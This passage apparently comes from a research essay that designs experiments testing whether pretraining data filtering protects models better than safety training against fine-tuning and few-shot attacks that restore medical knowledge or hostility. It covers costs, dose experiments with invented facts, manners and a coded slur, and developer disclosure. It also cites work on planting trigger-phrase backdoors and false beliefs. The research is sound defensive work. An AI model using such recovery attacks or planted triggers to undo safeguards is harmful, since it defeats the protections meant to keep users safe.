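A decisive test requires training new models. Suppose a team assembles 20 billion tokens of training text: 16 billion of ordinary web pages, 2 billion of medical text and 2 billion of hostile forum posts. Each target then makes up 10% of the corpus, close to the share that both filters above removed. Li and colleagues also measured the least toxicity under steering when forum text made up 10% of the training data.

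Medicine suits small models better than WMDP-Bio does, because a model can lose only what it would otherwise have learned. For example, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. In their largest model, about 77.5% of the measured loss of performance on viral sequences came from the one family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted best.

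The team would pretrain one base model on everything, one without the medical text and one without the forum posts. Because the team had added the target text itself, it would know which documents to remove and could set the recall, the share of target text removed. At 98% recall for both targets, a random 40 million tokens of each would remain. Extra web pages would bring every corpus back to 20 billion tokens. Ordinary web pages also contain some medicine and some hostility, which would shrink the measured effects, but the same pages would go into every model.

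A fourth base model should be trained with a random 10% of the corpus removed, to separate the effect of missing a subject from the effect of changing the corpus. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes such a control in a model trained further on Persian text. Deleting 7.79% of the tokens at random left accuracy on factual questions almost unchanged, whereas deleting the 8.50% that concerned the subjects of the questions lowered it. Deleting only the sentences that mentioned both a subject and its answer was not enough to produce the same drop, with an overall score of 25.8 compared with 20.6 when the subjects were missing altogether.

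The team would train two assistants from each base model. Both would learn from the same general conversations, and one would also learn to decline medical questions and to answer hostile messages politely. This safety material should stay out of pretraining, because the timing of its introduction has separate effects. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports benefits from introducing such material by the time pretraining is 20% complete. The team could also apply circuit breaking to copies of the finished models with little extra work.

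To put facts and hostility on one scale, the team could calculate how much of the original behaviour an attack of n tokens brings back:

r(n) = (score after the attack − floor) ÷ (score of the unfiltered model without safety training − floor)

For multiple-choice questions, the floor is the rate of guessing. For hostility, it is the rate at which the grader wrongly marks polite replies as hostile. Among the models with safety training, the quantity of interest is then

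D = [r_facts(unfiltered) − r_facts(filtered)] − [r_hostility(unfiltered) − r_hostility(filtered)]

Suppose an attack restores 90% of the facts and 95% of the hostility in the unfiltered model, and 40% of the facts and 90% of the hostility in the filtered one. D is then (0.90 − 0.40) − (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.45, so filtering protects far more against the recovery of facts than against the recovery of hostility. If D is near zero, filtering protects about equally against both. A negative second bracket would mean that the model without forum posts was easier to provoke, as Li and colleagues would expect.

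Three random seeds per condition would give only a rough estimate of D. If r varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of D is 2 × 0.05 ÷ √3, or about 0.06, so the team could easily miss a true difference smaller than 0.12. That precision is good enough here because the published contrast looks much larger.

### What it would cost

Pretraining a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Testing two targets with and without filtering, with and without safety training, and with three seeds gives 24 combinations. Most of them can share a base model, because safety training starts from a pretrained model and a single unfiltered model can serve both targets.

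The prices below use Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions that an H100, a common processor for AI training, costs $4 an hour and performs about 1.2 × 10^18 useful operations in that time.

| Plan | Pretraining runs | Operations | H100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain every combination afresh | 24 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 2,400 | $9,600 |
| Share base models between training states | 12 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1,200 | $4,800 |
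| Share the unfiltered model between targets too | 9 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 900 | $3,600 |
| Add the control with random text removed | 12 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1,200 | $4,800 |

Sharing therefore saves more than 60% of the pretraining. It also makes the comparison of training states more precise, since both assistants start with the same chance effects of pretraining. But an oddity in one unfiltered model would affect the results for both targets.

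The attacks add less computation. There are 18 assistants, excluding the random control. Attacking each one on both targets, with five learning rates per target and 305 million tokens per run (the amount in the biology study), would take about 3.3 × 10^20 operations, or a little under three pretraining runs. Labelling, failed runs and salaries would probably cost more than the computing.

A university group could run the experiment at this scale, but not with models of 6.9 billion weights, which take about 20,000 H100 hours per run by the count of Tice and colleagues. If the text shrinks in proportion to the model, nine runs at 100 million weights and nine at 300 million would together cost less than one run at a billion. Nine runs at 3 billion weights would cost about $32,000.

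### Planting invented facts and manners

The comparison above gives both targets the same share of the corpus, but each medical fact would still appear in far fewer documents than hostility does. A large D could therefore mean either that facts and propensities differ in kind or that they differ only in how many documents contain them.

To separate the two, the team could invent facts and manners and control how often each appears. They might invent a melting point for a nonexistent mineral, or a habit of disputing the smallest detail of a question before answering it. The team would plant different items in 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 short documents and leave some out of the corpus. With 20 facts and four manners at each level and 300 tokens per document, the planted text would total about 80 million tokens, or 0.4% of the corpus.

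A single pretraining run can include all of these experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one run of 210 billion tokens by changing 1.8% of the text. One experiment added texts about fictional entities, and another added texts that trained an unwanted response to a trigger phrase. The changes barely affected general performance. To check whether the experiments affected one another, they continued training existing models on the added texts and found negligible interactions.

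Their results also suggest that the range of doses is sensible. The score rose by about one percentage point when the answer to a test question appeared four times in training, and by 19 points when it appeared 144 times. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on between 500 and 40,000 documents that presented false claims as true. The models usually began treating a false claim as true after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. A fact about an imaginary mineral may need fewer, because it contradicts nothing. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones, but this was not true for implausible claims, so the team should record how many of its documents are distinct.

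The facts have to be planted during pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, reports that unlearning removes facts added by fine-tuning much faster than facts learned in pretraining. A test on facts added by fine-tuning would therefore make post-training look more thorough at removing knowledge than it is. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides invented facts in the style of ordinary web pages, with matching questions.

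Invented facts also solve the problem of guessing, because if all four options come from the same invented world, none looks more likely than another to a model that has not read the documents. The team could also test whether models work out facts they have not read. For example, it could describe a series of minerals whose melting points rise by equal steps, leave out one melting point, and ask for it.

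Manners are harder to invent well. If only members of a fictional club dispute details, a model has to learn a fact about the club as well as a manner, so some manners should come with such a cue and others without one. A model may also learn a manner without showing it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), values introduced in pretraining appeared in a model's behaviour on one test of AI risk only when the post-training text matched them. The team should therefore test for each manner in the base model, under few-shot prompting, and after both matching and neutral post-training.

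The items that appear in no document matter most. *No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data of image generators and found that some output was unsafe even when the data contained none. When the training images were real web images instead of synthetic ones, that rate was 23.1%. A model can apparently assemble some unwanted behaviour from harmless parts. If a few worked examples can bring out a manner that was never in the corpus, but not the melting point of a mineral the corpus never mentions, then the number of documents cannot explain that difference between propensities and knowledge.

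### A made-up code for insults

Coded slurs combine a hostile manner with a specific fact, so they can show which of the two a filter removes. Researchers could invent a group of people and a harmless-looking word that insults them. They could then add documents to the training data, some that explain the word and others that only use it. They would train one model with both kinds of document, one with only the explanations, one with only the uses, and one with neither. They would then test separately whether each model uses the word as an insult, recognises the insult in someone else's post, and insults the group in ordinary language.

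Worked examples in the prompts that use the word in plainly hostile sentences also reveal what it means, so the team should include some whose context doesn't. It should then train every model not to insult the group and count how many examples this takes. If exposure makes a behaviour easier to control, the models that had seen the code should need fewer examples.

### What to record

A single figure for durability depends too much on the chosen endpoint. At a billion weights, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as their token-filtered model to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. But by the end of a longer attack, the same two models were equally accurate on medical questions. Showing both results requires plotting loss and accuracy separately over the whole attack.

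The team should test often at the start of an attack. Maiwald and colleagues scored most of their models every 500 steps, and the two smallest had already recovered by the first check, so the results give only an upper limit on how many steps recovery took. At 3 billion weights they had four checkpoints, so they reported the cost of recovery as a range, $47 to $79. They also estimate that a single run of the biology attack would cost about $50 in processor time for someone who already had the data. Safeguards are easier to judge when results are reported in dollars rather than as a number of steps, such as 10,000.

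The team should also report results at two attack sizes, one matching the biology attack's token count and the other matching its share of the training text. The biology attack used 305 million tokens, which was 0.06% of that model's training text but would be 1.5% of the 20 billion tokens here. Matching the share would take 11 million tokens.

A filtered model may resist an attack simply because it is a worse model. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this by choosing earlier checkpoints of the better models, so that all the models started with the same loss on general knowledge. Experiments also need to measure damage to nearby subjects separately. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, document filtering raised the loss on general questions by 0.03 and on biology questions by 0.44. For hostility, the nearest subjects are probably informal conversation, serious discussion of prejudice and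 the recognition of abuse.

The experiment should also test every model with 16 worked examples in the prompt and, for factual questions, with a passage that contains the answer. All the models should answer correctly when given the passage. If they don't, the filter has damaged reading ability as well as knowledge.

Results at several model sizes matter because the published trends conflict. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. They note that this contradicts a result for language models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

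### What each explanation predicts

The table takes each explanation in its strong form, as a sufficient account of the contrast. "Provoke" covers few-shot prompting and fine-tuning attacks.

| Explanation | Both targets, 10% each | Invented items | Invented code | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure makes a propensity easier to control | After safety training, the model without forum posts is easier to provoke | Manners become easier to suppress as the dose rises | Models that saw the code need fewer examples to stop using it | At equal general ability, filtered models are no easier to provoke, at any dose |
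| Knowledge and propensities differ in kind | Filtering slows the return of facts far more than of hostility | At zero dose, worked examples bring out manners but not facts | Without the documents, the code is missing but ordinary insults remain | Facts and manners return equally fast at every dose, including zero |
| The stage of intervention decides | Filtering outlasts safety training for both targets | What never entered pretraining stays out, whether fact or manner | Filtering keeps out both the code and the insults | Filtering outlasts safety training for facts but not for hostility |
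| The number of documents decides | Facts resist more, because each appears in few documents | Facts and manners follow the same curve as the dose rises | A rare code disappears and a common one survives | A large gap between facts and manners at the same dose |

Three of the four explanations allow a gap between facts and hostility in the 10% comparison, and only the explanation by stage rules it out. The dose test is therefore the more informative of the two, and it also takes less compute, with three pretraining runs for three seeds.

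The claim about exposure is compatible with any of the others because it concerns how well later training works, not what filtering removes. Two of the explanations may well both be partly right. If so, D and the dose curves would show how much of the contrast each one accounts for, which we can't tell from the present evidence.

An unfavourable result would damage some explanations more than others. If facts and manners behaved alike in models with a billion weights, someone could still reply that larger models learn manners from fewer examples, or infer more facts. The runs at 100 million, 300 million and 3 billion weights would show whether the gap between facts and manners was at least changing with model size in the way that reply implies.

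### What developers would have to disclose

If the developers of commercial models described their data filters, researchers could get evidence at a scale that no university can afford. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that had described its filters precisely, and Casper and colleagues say that results are hard to compare when developers leave out figures such as how much data they removed.

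Reporting has not clearly improved since. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met between 1 and 10 of them. Of these releases, 14 adequately documented their reasons for processing data, 10 their methods and 6 their techniques. The other 14 releases, which had open training data and code, all met these three requirements, so the information is not inherently hard to provide. Across 24 comparisons within model families, later releases dropped details 38 times and added them 28 times. A developer with a low score may still have filtered its data, because the scores measure only documentation.

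Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an example of current practice. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its report's one paragraph on safety filtering says that the company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and some kinds of personal data, and that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". The paragraph does not give the share of text removed, the filters' recall or precision, or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

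The same report gives precise figures for post-training. It states that safety examples made up 1.6% of one training set and that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. It also reports how many of 99 hardware and software failures during one training run the system repaired by itself. Reflection seems not to have considered the effect of filtering important enough to measure. If the hypothesis about knowledge is right, the company has also filtered mainly the content for which filtering protects least, and has left for later the content for which it protects most. It may have had other reasons for removing sexual content and personal data.

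To be useful for this question, a developer's report would need to state:

- what the filter was meant to remove, at which stages of training, and whether it worked on documents or tokens
- the share of documents and of tokens removed at each stage, and what replaced them
- recall and precision on a labelled sample of the real corpus, with the threshold used
- whether rewritten or synthetic text, or post-training, brought the subject back in
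- scores for a filtered and an unfiltered model, even small ones, before and after a stated attack
- which of these facts still hold for later versions of the model

A developer has good reason to keep some details private, because a list of blocked terms or removed documents could help someone find the material. Publishing percentages and test scores carries little of that risk.

A common format matters as much as willingness to publish. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the content of model cards, the short documents that accompany released models, varies mainly with the developer and hardly with how widely people use the model. If two developers each reported 98% recall on test sets they chose themselves, readers could not tell whose filter missed more.
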